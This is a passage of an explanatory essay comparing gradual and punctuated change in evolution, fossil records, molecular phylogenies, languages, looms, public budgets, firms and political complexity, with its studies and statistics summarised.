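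Levinthal's account also fits the bacteria that evolved to eat citrate. They already had the gene for the transport protein, and a small change brought it into use in new conditions. In both cases, a small step had a large effect because it gave access to an abundant resource.

### What foresight and recombination change

Fisher's argument against large steps assumes that mutations are unguided, and biologists have good grounds for this assumption. In 1952 Joshua and Esther Lederberg pressed a velvet pad onto a dish of bacterial colonies and used it to print the same pattern onto several dishes that contained an antibiotic. Resistant colonies grew at the same positions on each dish, so the resistant bacteria must have existed before they met the drug. *The Philosophy of Evolutionary Theory* (2024) discusses this experiment, which biologists widely take to refute the idea that mutations are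 guided. It adds that microbes which mutate faster when starved do not support the idea either, because their mutations are more frequent but still unguided.

Inventors aim at a target, though often badly, and even poor aim makes large steps much more likely to help. Suppose an inventor's changes move, on average, a fraction b of their length towards the target, with the same scatter around that average as before. The chance that a change helps becomes 1 − Φ(√n(r/2z − b)). For 25 traits and a step as long as the whole distance to the optimum, a blind change has a 0.6 percent chance of helping. The chance rises to nearly 7 percent when b is 0.2, and to 50 percent when b is 0.5. The penalty on large steps depends heavily on ignorance, so it should be weakest where inventors have a good theory, as Hertz did with Maxwell's equations.

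An inventor who can foresee how a technique will develop may not foresee how people will use it. The radio engineers understood their transmitters well but mistook their largest market for a nuisance. An inventor may therefore take large, well-aimed steps towards one use when another that nobody planned for turns out to matter more. This is perhaps why modest changes that reach a new use have had such large effects.

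Inventors can also work through stages in which a design performs worse or loses money. Selection does not ordinarily carry a population through a harmful step, even if the next step would more than make up for it. Nichol and colleagues describe an experiment on five mutations that together protect *E. coli* against an antibiotic. The five can arise in 120 different orders, but selection can produce them in only 18. An engineer who knows that two changes fail separately but work together can make both at once. Investors can also fund a design while it loses money. In 1765 James Watt thought of his separate condenser, which greatly reduced the fuel that a steam engine burned. It took eleven years and two successive backers to put the first commercial engines to work.

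Recombination also weakens Fisher's argument. Sex reshuffles genes within a species, but organisms rarely combine parts from distant lineages, and the captured bacterium is famous because it is so unusual. Inventors routinely combine parts from very different technologies. Each borrowed part has already been tested, so the combination can be a large step without being a random one.

How separate the parts are also matters. In Fisher's model every change disturbs every trait, and Orr found that this slows adaptation in complex organisms. Adaptation slows less when a mutation affects only some of the traits. If an organism falls short in only 9 of its 25 traits, a mutation of size 0.5 has about a 0.11 chance of helping when it affects all 25, but about a 0.23 chance when it affects only those nine. Engineers often deliberately keep parts separate by using standard fittings, which let them change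 an engine without touching the wagons.

Inventors can't always make a leap by combining existing technologies. In 1804 Richard Trevithick put a high-pressure steam engine on wheels and ran it on a tramway at an ironworks in Wales. It hauled ten tons of iron, but the engine's weight broke the cast-iron rails. He had combined two established technologies in one step, but each had developed without the other and they did not yet fit together. Engineers spent the next quarter of a century developing stronger rails, better boilers and lighter locomotives before the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830.

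## Long stability and short bursts in the history of life

A lineage that takes only small steps can still change unevenly if it takes thousands of them in one period and hardly any in the next. In *Tempo and Mode in Evolution* (1944), the American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson distinguished the rate of evolutionary change, which he called tempo, from the way change happens, which he called mode. Mode includes, for example, whether a lineage splits in two or changes as a whole.

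Simpson used fossils to compare rates of evolution. Genera of bivalves had lasted roughly ten times as long as genera of carnivorous mammals, which suggested to him that the carnivores had evolved much faster. He thought that about nine-tenths of the fossil evidence fitted the transformation of whole lineages. He proposed "quantum evolution", a rapid shift to a new way of life, to explain the origin of families, orders and other large groups. He knew that some lineages barely change, but he regarded change as the normal state of a population.

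Jablonski treats tempo and mode as separate axes, so gradual transformation and punctuated equilibrium are only two of the possible combinations. A lineage might also change in bursts without splitting, or split many times and hardly change.

### Eldredge and Gould's argument

In 1972, two American palaeontologists, Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, published *Punctuated Equilibria: An Alternative to Phyletic Gradualism*. They argued that species normally change little, and that palaeontologists had overlooked this because they expected to see one species slowly turn into the next.

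They started from the biologist Ernst Mayr's 1954 account of how species form. In a large, widespread species, interbreeding mixes local differences back into the whole, so the species changes little. A small group cut off at the edge of the species' range escapes this mixing. It often lives in unusual conditions, so selection pushes it in a new direction, and a useful variant can spread through it quickly. After enough change, its members no longer interbreed with the parent species even if they meet again.

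Eldredge and Gould asked what palaeontologists would find if most species formed like this. Suppose a species takes 50,000 years to form in a small area, then spreads over a range 100 times as large and lives there for 5 million years. Other things being equal, only about one in 10,000 of its fossils would come from the time when it was forming. Someone digging elsewhere in the range would find the parent species unchanged through many layers of rock, and then the new species, with no intermediate forms. The new species would seem to appear suddenly because it had arrived from somewhere else.

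Eldredge had seen something like this in *Phacops*, a trilobite whose eyes consist of columns of lenses. In the Devonian rocks of the American Midwest, animals with 18 columns persisted for a long time and then gave way to animals with 17. In New York, at the edge of the ancient sea, he found a population in which the number of columns varied.

Darwin had also argued that new forms start out local, but he used this to explain why intermediates were missing. Eldredge and Gould treated the lack of change within species as evidence in its own right. They claimed that most species change little for most of their existence, and that most change happens when lineages split. By 1866 Darwin had come close to the first claim, but he never tied change to splitting. The two claims need separate tests because a species could stay the same for a long time and then change quickly without splitting.

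### How long a burst lasts

Supporters usually put the length of a burst at 50,000 to 100,000 years. Gould also suggested a relative standard, that a species should form in about 1 percent or less of the time it then exists. For a species that lasts 4 million years, that would be about 40,000 years or less. In many rock formations, a single layer represents about that much time.

A change that looks sudden in the fossil record can still have happened in small steps. The botanist Ledyard Stebbins imagined a 40-gram mouse evolving into a 6-tonne elephant under selection too weak for a biologist to measure its effect from one generation to the next. He calculated that this would take about 12,000 generations, or 60,000 years at five years a generation. The animals would grow by only about 0.1 percent per generation, but a palaeontologist would probably find a mouse in one layer and an elephant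 in the next.

Punctuated equilibrium is the claim that evolution proceeds at an uneven pace, which is compatible with small steps in every generation. Many readers thought it ruled out such small steps, partly because Gould wrote sympathetically about Goldschmidt and his "hopeful monsters".

Whether species form this fast is less clear. Lieberman and Strotz, in *Punctuated equilibria from 2008 to 2023*, cite one theoretical estimate that speciation takes about 10,000 generations on average. They also cite work suggesting that barriers to interbreeding take tens of thousands to millions of generations to evolve. At the upper end of that range, speciation would be far too slow to count as a burst.

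### The replies

The biologist Richard Dawkins argued in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) that Eldredge and Gould had attacked a view no Darwinian held, that evolution runs at a constant speed. He compared it to assuming that the Israelites crossed the Sinai desert at an even pace. According to the Bible, the crossing took 40 years. The distance is perhaps 200 miles, so an even pace would mean that they packed up every morning and moved 24 yards, which no historian believes. Dawkins did think it would be radical to claim that evolution has only two speeds, fast and zero. In his own view, rates vary continuously, and stasis is the slow end of the range.

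Dawkins was right about Darwin, who denied from the first edition of the *Origin* that evolution proceeds at an even pace. But Dawkins was less fair to palaeontologists. Simpson, one of the most influential of them, had interpreted nine-tenths of the evidence as the transformation of whole lineages and treated stasis as a curiosity. Eldredge and Gould were correcting an expectation that palaeontologists really held about how often lineages change, even if few people had defended constant speed.

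The population geneticists Brian Charlesworth, Russell Lande and Montgomery Slatkin replied in *A Neo-Darwinian Commentary on Macroevolution* (1982) that ordinary selection can produce both stability and bursts. Selection against extremes keeps a trait near its average, and selection for one extreme can change it fast enough to look instantaneous in the fossil record. Large populations respond to selection too, so rapid change does not require a small isolated group. The three also saw no general reason why change should require a species to split. Populations within one species can differ markedly in form and still interbreed, while some separate species look almost identical.

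This reply removed the need for a special mechanism. But because the theory allows any pace of change, Charlesworth, Lande and Slatkin could not use genetics to predict how often each pace occurs, and that evidence had to come from fossils.

### Counting trends, wanderings and stasis

For three decades, reviewers who read many of the same case studies disagreed about which pattern was usual. They relied on verbal descriptions, and some palaeontologists saw a gentle trend where others saw stasis with some noise. Hunt (2007), in *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis*, replaced these judgements with a statistical comparison. Slides that he prepared for a Paleontological Society short course list 251 series of measurements from 53 lineages, with 6 to 114 samples per series. Most lineages contributed several traits, such as shell length and shape.

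Hunt fitted three models to each series. In the directional model, a trait changes by a random amount in each unit of time, with mean μ and variance σ². After t units, the total change has mean μt and variance σ²t. The random walk is the same model with μ set to zero, so change has no preferred direction. In the stasis model, the samples vary around a fixed mean, and their variance does not grow with time.

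The predictions of these models diverge over time. Suppose the typical random move is 1 unit. After 100 moves, a random walk will typically be about 10 units from where it started, while a trend that adds 1 unit per move will be about 100 units away. A trait in stasis will be no further from its average than it was at the beginning.

The directional model fits at least as well as the random walk, because it contains the random walk as a special case. Hunt therefore used a score that penalizes extra parameters. The directional model scored best in only 5 percent of the series, and the rest divided about equally between random walks and stasis. Two larger surveys followed. *Simple versus complex models of trait evolution and stasis* (Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard, 2015) added models in which a trait jumps once or switches from one pattern to another. Kjetil Voje published the other survey in 2016.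 The surveys share some of their data, so they are not independent.

| Survey | Series | Directional | Stasis throughout | Random walk or more complex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunt | 251 | 5% | about 47% | about 47% (random walk only) |
| Voje | 450 | 12% | 34% | 54% |
| Hunt and colleagues | 709 | 9% | 38% | 53% |

In 63 percent of the series that Hunt and colleagues analysed, the best model included stasis for at least part of the time, and in only 13 percent did it include any period of directional change. Longer series were less likely to show stasis throughout. The rarity of sustained trends supports Eldredge and Gould against the older expectation, but well under half of the series in the two larger surveys show uninterrupted stasis.

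Trends may be more or less rare than these results suggest. *Evolutionary Mode in Fossil Sequences*, an earlier abstract on such a survey, notes that palaeontologists like to study lineages that seem to be changing, so published series probably contain too many trends. Other biases work in the opposite direction. A trend of 0.1 per step takes 100 steps to match the typical distance of a random walk with steps of 1, so Hunt's method can easily miss a weak trend in a short series. In his slides, sampling error also makes up 44 percent of the variation on average. Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, found that realistic measurement errors make the variance σ² extremely difficult to estimate. The estimate is often negative, which is impossible for a variance, so researchers have to set it to zero and may then overestimate or underestimate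 the trend.

Gaps in the rock cause another problem. *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* describes a simulation of how known patterns of evolution would appear in realistic layers of limestone. Two neighbouring samples might lie less than a thousand years apart, or more than half a million if deposition had stopped between them. Rare long gaps made steady trends look like bursts, much as Darwin had argued in 1859, but stasis was still recognisable. The evidence that species often stay the same is therefore more reliable than the evidence that they change in bursts.

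### A dispute over the word stasis

Lieberman and Strotz, who defend punctuated equilibrium, think the surveys undercount stasis. Eldredge and Gould required only that the oldest and youngest members of a species be statistically indistinguishable, not that a trait scatter evenly around a fixed average. A random walk that ends near its starting point would meet their definition of stasis, but Hunt's method may classify it as a random walk.

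Voje emphasizes that a trait that moves back and forth may change more in total than one that follows a trend, even though it ends close to where it began. He concludes that species evolve substantially without splitting. Lieberman and Strotz reply that this back-and-forth movement is what Eldredge and Gould meant by stasis.

Both sides accept that net change is often small, and this is the evidence that matters against steady transformation. But the older definition also has a weakness, because a test on small samples often misses a real difference, so a palaeontologist with poor material would report more stasis than one with good material. The surveys at least treat all the models alike.

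### Why species stay the same

Small net change is puzzling because living populations contain heritable variation in most traits, and biologists often measure strong selection on those traits. A species that could change considerably in a few centuries may look much the same after a million years.

Selection itself may keep a trait stable. If the best size for a bird stays the same, selection removes birds that are too large or too small. But this doesn't explain why the best size would stay the same for a million years while climates, predators and food supplies change. One answer is that species follow their habitats. The British geologist Russell Coope identified a dung beetle in ice-age deposits in England that now lives on the Tibetan plateau. As the climate warmed, the species moved instead of adapting to a warmer England.

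Habitat tracking cannot explain every case of stasis. The tar pits at Rancho La Brea in Los Angeles trapped animals during several large climate changes. Lieberman and Strotz review studies of birds and mammals from these pits, including eagles, owls, dire wolves and sabretoothed cats. The studies found mostly stasis, with a few random walks and no steady trends, even though all the fossils come from one place.

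Conditions may also change back before a species has evolved much. Hunt and colleagues simulated traits that adapt to temperature, using a detailed record of past climate. With realistic settings, the simulated series reproduced important features of the fossil series, including how often stasis occurred. Other species could have a similar effect. *Coevolutionary alternation as an ecological cause for stasis* examines the idea that predators or parasites switch between victim species. A heavily attacked species evolves stronger defences, its enemies turn to an easier target, and the defences, which have disadvantages of their own, decline again.

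Species are also made up of distinct local populations. In 1987 the biologist Douglas Futuyma argued that local populations adapt all the time, but that most of these adaptations disappear when the populations meet again and interbreed. If a population has become a separate species in the meantime, it keeps its changes. This would link lasting change to splitting even if evolution were no faster during a split than at other times. Gould came to favour this explanation over Mayr's.

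Gould originally favored the idea that a species' genes and development resist change. This explanation has held up least well, because breeders can change most traits. Each of the other explanations can be true of different species, and biologists have no good estimate of how much each contributes.

### Does change cluster at splits?

Researchers can test the link between change and splitting using living species, without fossils. Two living species have had the same time to evolve since their common ancestor. If change depends only on time, both should have changed by about the same amount, whereas if each split adds a burst of change, the species whose line of descent split more often should have changed more.

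In *Large Punctuational Contribution of Speciation to Evolutionary Divergence at the Molecular Level* (2006), Mark Pagel, Chris Venditti and Andrew Meade modelled the genetic change x between the root of an evolutionary tree and each living species as x = nβ + g. Here n is the number of splits along the way, β is the change that each split adds, and g is the change that builds up gradually. For example, if g is 0.28 changes per DNA site and eight splits add 0.01 each, splits account for 0.08 out of 0.36, or 22 percent. The researchers estimated roughly the same share from real trees, and it was similar for animals, plants and fungi.

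So the gradual part was more than three times as large as the bursts. The estimate also concerns DNA, whereas Eldredge and Gould wrote about the shapes of fossils. A statistical artefact can also imitate bursts. When a DNA site changes twice along a branch with no splits, researchers usually see at most one change, but a split between the two changes may reveal both. Parts of a tree with more known species therefore seem to have evolved more. Pagel, Venditti and Meade tested for this effect and excluded the trees that showed it. Budd and Mann (2025), in *Evolutionary Tempo, Supertaxa, and Living Fossils*, still list it among the factors that make a link between species splits and DNA change harder to establish, and note that not all studies have found clear evidence of such a link.

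They also offer an explanation that needs no bursts. In their model, each lineage has its own tempo, which sets its rates of splitting, extinction and genetic change together. Short generations, for instance, might raise all three. Fast lineages would then split more and change more, even though splitting would not cause the change.

### Mammals and body size

Pagel and Meade returned to the question sixteen years after their study of DNA. In *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism*, Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade (2022) used a more flexible model to analyse the body mass of 2,859 mammal species. Earlier models had mostly explained large changes either by special jumps or by periods in which body size varied more widely. The new model separates a shift in average size from a change in "evolvability", meaning how widely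 an ancestor's descendants vary in size.

The model gives the logarithm of a species' mass as

α + Σ βⱼtⱼ + e, where e has variance σ² Σ υⱼtⱼ.

The ancestor of all mammals had log mass α. Each branch j between that ancestor and the species lasted tⱼ million years. On most branches βⱼ is zero and size changes only at random, at a background rate σ². Where βⱼ is not zero, the average log mass changes by βⱼtⱼ. The factor υⱼ multiplies the background rate and is normally 1. A value of 4 means that the variance builds up four times as fast in that group.

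The fitted tree contains 417 directional shifts and 119 changes in evolvability. A typical shift multiplied or divided body mass by about five. The largest increase was nearly a hundredfold, on a 7.6-million-year branch leading to a group of baleen whales. Elephant shrews shrank by more than a hundredfold on a branch lasting only 2.25 million years. Shifts in size rarely coincided with changes in evolvability, and including both in the model improved the fit far more than including either alone.

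Pagel and colleagues conclude that large shifts need no special mechanism. They interpret the shifts as biased random walks, in which each generation takes a small random step but steps in one direction are slightly more common. The bias could be very slight. At one generation a year, the elephant shrews needed to shrink by an average of about 0.0002 percent per generation. Even if the whole change took 50,000 years, the average would be only about 0.01 percent. The researchers also estimated how much variation new mutations would supply along each branch, and the observed shifts generally required less.

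This supports small steps, but the same results are evidence against an even pace. Steady change should produce larger shifts on longer branches, but the size of a shift was only weakly related to the length of its branch and hardly grew at all after about 10 million years. Pagel and colleagues suggest that the change may happen at or near the time of speciation, with little afterwards. They found a similar pattern in pairs of fossil mammals separated by about a tenth of the time.

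Their calculation of mutations does not fit that suggestion well, because it counts the mutations that would arise along the whole branch. If a shift took only 1 percent of the branch, new mutations would have supplied only 1 percent as much variation, and selection would have had to rely more on variation already in the population. That is quite possible, as breeders have shown, but the comparison does not demonstrate it. The comparison shows that small steps could have produced the shifts, but data on living species cannot show the steps themselves.

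The "gradualism" in the title also partly reflects a different kind of steadiness, in the total number of shifts across all mammals. Shifts accumulated in proportion to the number of lineages, at roughly one for every eight, with no marked break at the mass extinction 66 million years ago. Thousands of lineages can produce a fairly regular total even if each one changes in bursts. Since a tree gains lineages by splitting, one would expect this regularity whether time or splitting triggers the shifts.

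### Cephalopods, proteins and languages

Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life*, built the burst into their model from the start. The amount of evolution along a branch is

d = μτr + s.

The branch lasts for a time τ, and gradual change accumulates at an average rate μ, which the factor r adjusts for each branch. The last term, s, is a burst that does not depend on how long the branch lasts. The researchers compared this model with one without s. They also allowed for hidden splits, where one of the two lineages left no known descendants. Each hidden split adds another burst to the branch.

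Douglas and colleagues got their most striking result from cephalopods, the group that includes squids, octopuses and nautiluses. They analysed 153 traits across 27 living species and 52 fossils, and attributed 99 percent of the change to bursts when lineages split. They estimated that a single burst altered about 7 traits, whereas gradual change would alter fewer than 2 over 500 million years.

No other data set came close to this figure. For a family of ancient enzymes that help cells build proteins, the share was 27 percent. Of 11 standard genetic data sets, five favoured the model with bursts, three favoured the model without them, and three were inconclusive. In simulations with known answers, the method was sometimes inconclusive but rarely selected the wrong model, so the mixed result is probably genuine.

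Douglas and colleagues also applied the method to 161 Indo-European languages, 52 of them ancient. Their data recorded cognates, which are words with a common origin, such as the Spanish *criatura* and the English *creature*. Bursts accounted for 24 percent of the change, but the team estimated that a split added only about as much change as 130 years of gradual evolution. They dated the start of the family's spread to around 6000 BCE, close to the 6150 BCE that other researchers had obtained from the same data with a gradual model.

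There are good reasons to doubt that the 99 percent figure describes cephalopod evolution in general. The traits are discrete, such as the number of fins or the shape of the shell, so they would not show a slow change in size within a species. Researchers also tend to record traits that distinguish groups, which are unlikely to change within a species. Douglas and colleagues point out that some traits depend on each other, so the loss of a shell changes several entries at once. They also warn that the large burst on the nautilus line is a false positive, since the living animal has the same recorded traits as its ancient relative.

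The hidden splits make the result harder to interpret. A tree of 79 species has at most 156 branches, and the model added about 111 hidden splits, so roughly four in ten of the inferred bursts belong to splits nobody has observed. A long branch with many hidden splits can contain many small bursts, which together look much like gradual change.

Budd and Mann's explanation would also apply here. If some lineages both split more often and change faster, their branches will be short but still contain a lot of change. The amount of change will then seem to depend little on time, and the model of Douglas and colleagues would tend to fit this as a burst at each split. The model includes a factor r that lets some branches evolve faster than others, but it treats this variation as unrelated to how often a lineage splits.

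### What the two studies disagree about

Pagel and colleagues mainly defend the idea that evolution proceeds in small steps, while Douglas and colleagues mainly dispute that it proceeds at an even pace. These positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A burst that the 2025 model treats as instantaneous may have lasted tens of thousands of years, which is long enough for the small steps of the 2022 model. Douglas and colleagues note that "instantaneous" depends on the timescale. Both teams also found change that does not simply build up with time.

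The two studies do differ on what happens between the large changes. In the mammals, body size changes along every branch with no consistent direction, and only 417 of 5,421 branches, about 8 percent, also have a directional shift. The cephalopods change very little between splits. Some of this difference may come from the data, because body mass varies continuously, while a fin is either present or absent. Running both models on the same animals and traits would help test this.

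Neither study recorded a lineage splitting. To test whether rapid change accompanies splitting, palaeontologists need closely spaced fossils of a parent species and its descendant from before, during and after the split, and few such series exist. One of the best comes from bryozoans, small colonial sea animals whose Caribbean fossils Alan Cheetham measured in the 1980s. Most of his species stayed almost the same for 2 to 6 million years. New ones appeared within about 160,000 years, roughly the spacing of his samples, and several parent species survived alongside their descendants.

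Closer sampling can also change how scientists interpret an old example. Lieberman and Strotz describe a lineage of ocean plankton that palaeontologists had long cited as a case of one species gradually turning into another. In 2009 Pincelli Hull and Richard Norris showed that the lineage had split. The new species diverged quickly by geological standards, but slowly enough that an ecologist living at the time would have called the change gradual.

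## Long stability and short bursts in languages, institutions and states

Eldredge and Gould claimed that species mostly stay the same, and that most change comes when a lineage splits. Scholars have since looked for the same pattern in human affairs. Languages are the natural place to start because they also split, as Latin did into French, Spanish and Romanian. Linguists can also count how many words have changed in each lineage.

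### Do languages change faster when they split?

*Languages evolve in punctuational bursts* (Atkinson, Meade and colleagues, 2008) studied vocabulary with the method that Pagel, Venditti and Meade had used on DNA two years earlier. It examined family trees for Bantu, Indo-European and Austronesian languages, which together make up more than a third of the world's languages. The length of a path through a tree measures how many words speakers replaced between the ancestral language and a living one. In every family, paths with more splits were longer, as would be expected if each split added a burst of change.

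Atkinson and colleagues attributed 31 percent of the vocabulary differences among Bantu languages to splits, 21 percent among Indo-European languages and 9.5 percent among Austronesian ones. In the Polynesian branch of Austronesian, the share was about 33 percent. The researchers suggested two causes. Polynesians settled the Pacific in a series of small groups, and a small group may change its speech quickly, much as Mayr thought a small isolated population could evolve quickly. People may also change how they talk to set themselves apart. Roberts (2025) discusses language bursts alongside schismogenesis, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's term for the tendency of groups to magnify their differences.

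As an example of the second cause, Atkinson and colleagues cited Noah Webster, who argued in 1789 that national honour required Americans to have their own system of language, and later published an American dictionary. Webster illustrates the motive well, but his best-known changes were to spelling, and British and American speakers still share the basic vocabulary that the study counted.

Even on these figures, most vocabulary change happened between splits, from about two-thirds in Polynesian to nine-tenths in Austronesian as a whole. The bursts may also depend on how researchers measure change. Holman and Wichmann (2016), in *New Evidence from Linguistic Phylogenetics Identifies Limits to Punctuational Change*, got the same result as Atkinson and colleagues when they used branch lengths, but the effect disappeared when they applied an automated measure of divergence to a much larger dataset.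 Languages that had gone through more splits were no more different from an outside relative than languages that had gone through fewer. The later estimate by Douglas and colleagues for Indo-European is close to the 2008 figure, but both teams relied on linguists' judgements about which words share an origin.

### Words and looms in Southeast Asia

Buckley, Kopp and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting modes of cultural evolution*, compared the languages and looms of the Kra-Dai peoples, who live in southern China and mainland Southeast Asia and include the Thai and the Lao. Mothers usually teach their daughters to weave, so families pass on looms somewhat as they pass on language. The researchers compared words for 90 basic concepts, such as "water" and "nose", in about 100 languages, and 216 traits of 29 looms.

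They found that the basic words had changed at broadly similar rates across the family, while the looms had changed very unevenly. Weavers on the island of Hainan still use a loom made of a few sticks, which they brace with their feet. Its design is almost identical to that of a loom from a grave about 4,500 years old. On the mainland, weavers put the loom in a frame. Those in northern Vietnam and Laos then developed much more elaborate frames, mostly within the last thousand years. In a few places, weavers seem to have replaced their old loom outright with a type copied from others.

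Buckley and colleagues think the difference lies partly in how the parts depend on each other. A speaker can replace one word and the rest of the language still works, but a random change to a loom will probably damage it. A useful change, though, can make several others possible. For example, an overhead beam can support a heavier reed, the comb that keeps the threads in order, which the weaver swings to beat the cloth tight. It can also hold parts that the weaver works with foot pedals. The frame then becomes hard to change because so much depends on it, and the team did find that the most basic features of looms changed most slowly.

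Buckley and colleagues also propose a more general rule, that change is smoother where selection is weaker, but this is a conjecture from a few cases. As Charlesworth, Lande and Slatkin pointed out about species, strong selection can keep a trait stable as well as change it quickly. The dependence between parts therefore seems to explain more here than the strength of selection does.

The contrast between words and looms is probably real but less sharp than it sounds. Assuming a constant rate of word change, the researchers estimated that the language family was nearly 9,000 years old, which they considered unrealistic. The estimate fell to about 5,300 years when they let the rate vary between branches. Part of the problem may be that linguists have missed related words in one branch. The word list also covers only things that nearly every language names, and the team expects that newer words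 would have behaved differently. For the looms, the researchers inferred bursts from the family tree and archaeology. Unlike Douglas and colleagues, they did not fit a model with a separate term for bursts.

The looms also don't show the link between rapid change and splitting that Eldredge and Gould proposed. The Tai Phake of Assam, in north-east India, speak a language from the branch whose speakers developed the elaborate looms. Yet they weave on a type of loom that archaeologists date to more than 2,500 years ago. Either they left before the new looms appeared, or they are an unrelated people who adopted the language and kept their own loom.

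### Why policy stays the same and then changes

Political scientists borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from palaeontology. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used it in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) for a pattern they had found in several areas of US policy, in which officials make small adjustments for years and then suddenly make a large change. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006), they and their colleagues explain how they think this happens.

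People can consciously attend to only one thing at a time, and a legislature can debate only a few issues at once. Governments therefore leave most issues to small communities of specialists, which together can work on thousands at the same time, away from public attention. If a single interest dominates one of these communities, it has what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. That interest controls the institutions that make the decisions, and a simple, attractive image of the policy maintains public support. Civilian nuclear power in the United States had such a monopoly while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise.

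A policy monopoly resists pressure for change through negative feedback, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a constant temperature. American institutions also make change harder, since a reformer may have to get past committees, both houses of Congress, the president and the courts. But pressure can build up, and a dramatic event, or many small ones, may then change how people see the issue, as when opponents of nuclear power drew attention to its dangers. People who had stayed out of the issue get involved, and the feedback becomes positive because each sign of interest attracts more interest. Congress and the president take up the issue and may make a large change. They often also set up new agencies or rules that remain after public attention moves on, and policy becomes stable again.

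Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of US crime policy. Until the late 1960s, the federal government played a fairly small part in fighting crime. Then press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it rose together, while riots broke out in many cities. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Crime was rising too, but the researchers think the combined rise in attention mattered more. They can't say which of the three measures drove the others.

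Friction alone can turn steady pressure into sudden change. Suppose a problem grows by one unit a year, and officials do nothing until policy is ten units behind, then catch up completely. Policy stays the same for nine years and changes by ten units in the tenth, which is a threshold effect. If friction were the only cause, however, all the jumps would be about the same size. Positive feedback allows a modest event to set off a very large change. Baumgartner and colleagues compare this to a pile of sand, where steadily adding grains causes many small landslides and a few huge ones.

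### What the budgets look like

Public budgets provide thousands of changes to analyse, so researchers can test the theory without deciding case by case what counts as a burst. If each budget change were the sum of many small, independent pressures, the changes should roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

The table compares two invented governments that each make 1,000 annual changes to items in their budgets. For both, the average change is zero and the standard deviation is 5 percent. The first government's changes follow a normal distribution. For the second, 960 changes come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 percent, and the other 40 from one with a standard deviation of 23 percent.

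| Size of change, up or down | First government (normal) | Second government (punctuated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 2% | 311 | 658 |
| 2% to 5% | 372 | 297 |
| 5% to 20% | 317 | 30 |
| Over 20% | 0 | 15 |

The second government makes about twice as many tiny changes as the first and a tenth as many changes of 5 to 20 percent. It also makes 15 changes of more than 20 percent, while the first would make one that large about once in 16,000 changes. The average and standard deviation are the same for both governments, so they don't reveal these differences.

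Statisticians can describe the difference with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for the first government and about 54 for the second. Because a few extreme values can dominate kurtosis, policy researchers often use a variant called L-kurtosis, which is more reliable in small samples. Workman and Thomas (2024) note that there is still much debate about whether L-kurtosis measures what the theory is about.

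In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) found the second kind of pattern in many Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary. They concluded that the sizes of budget changes follow a power law, in which the frequency of changes falls by a constant factor each time their size doubles. Increases were more punctuated than cuts in most systems, and local budgets were less punctuated than those of higher levels of government.

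The power law is doubtful. Researchers had mostly identified it by plotting the sizes and frequencies of changes on logarithmic scales and looking for a straight line, but several other distributions can also look straight on such a plot. Fatke (2019), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, ran a stricter test on budget data that Christian Breunig and Jones had published in 2011. He could not rule out a power law or show that it fitted better than three alternatives. The tail of the overall data had only about 60 observations, too few to decide. The main finding still stands, that very small and very large changes are more common than a normal distribution allows, but "general empirical law" is too strong a name for it.

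Even a clear power law would be weak evidence for any particular cause. In *Power Law Distributions, 1/f Noise, Long-Memory Time Series*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi notes that many mechanisms can produce the same distribution, so researchers need to test other consequences of the mechanism they favour. In the second invented government, each programme might be calm for 24 years out of 25 and then change sharply, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect. Or a few programmes might be volatile every year and many always calm. The table would be the same in both cases because it doesn't record the order of the changes.

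Baumgartner and six co-authors (2009) compared institutions within the United States, Belgium and Denmark. In each country, kurtosis was highest in the institutions where decisions are hardest to reach. Institutions in the same country face the same problems, so outside events can't easily explain why their kurtosis differs. The comparison is therefore better evidence for friction than the shape of any one distribution.

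### Upheaval and steady change in firms

Elaine Romanelli and Michael Tushman made a similar argument about companies in *Organizational Transformation as Punctuated Equilibrium* (1994). They followed American minicomputer makers founded in the late 1960s, and called a transformation revolutionary if a company changed its strategy, structure and distribution of power all within two years. Most transformations they found were revolutionary, and small changes did not accumulate into a transformation. Companies were more likely to transform after a major change in their environment or the arrival of a new chief executive.

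In *The Art of Continuous Change* (1997), a study of product development at six computer firms, Shona Brown and Kathleen Eisenhardt found instead that the successful firms kept changing, without long quiet periods. Their managers set clear priorities and responsibilities but otherwise left developers free to improvise. The firms also ran many cheap experiments and moved from one project to the next on a regular schedule.

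These studies conflict less than they appear to, because a firm can continually bring out new products while the same people run it in the same way. Brown and Eisenhardt's evidence suggests that firms can adapt without upheaval, but it doesn't show that whole organisations transform gradually. They also studied only six firms, which they chose partly for how well the firms were doing.

It is also unclear how well "punctuated" describes the minicomputer makers. A two-year change takes up a fifth of the life of a ten-year-old company. Under Gould's 1 percent standard for species, it would have to happen within about five weeks.

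### Chiefdoms, states and the Seshat database

Anthropologists have long disagreed about whether societies become more complex one stage at a time or can skip stages. In *Rise and fall of political complexity in island South-East Asia and the Pacific* (2010), Thomas Currie and colleagues tested this on 84 Austronesian-speaking societies. They sorted the societies into four levels: those with no leader above the local community, simple chiefdoms, complex chiefdoms, and states. They then used a family tree of the languages to infer how the societies' ancestors had probably organised themselves, and compared six models of how political organisation changes.

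In the best model, societies rose or fell one level at a time. In a close second, they also rose one level at a time but could fall several at once. The researchers found no sign that any society had skipped a level on the way up.

Currie and colleagues' result therefore supports the claim of small steps, as far as a four-level scale can, but it provides little evidence about pace. A society might take a thousand years to rise one level, or do it within a lifetime. Between 1782 and 1810, Kamehameha I united the rival chiefdoms of Hawaii into one kingdom, a rise of one level at most on this scale.

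Seshat, a database built by historians and archaeologists, provides better evidence about timing. In 2018 Peter Turchin and a large team used it to study 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. They found that population, territory, layers of government, writing, money and other features tend to increase together, so closely that a single score captures about three-quarters of the variation.

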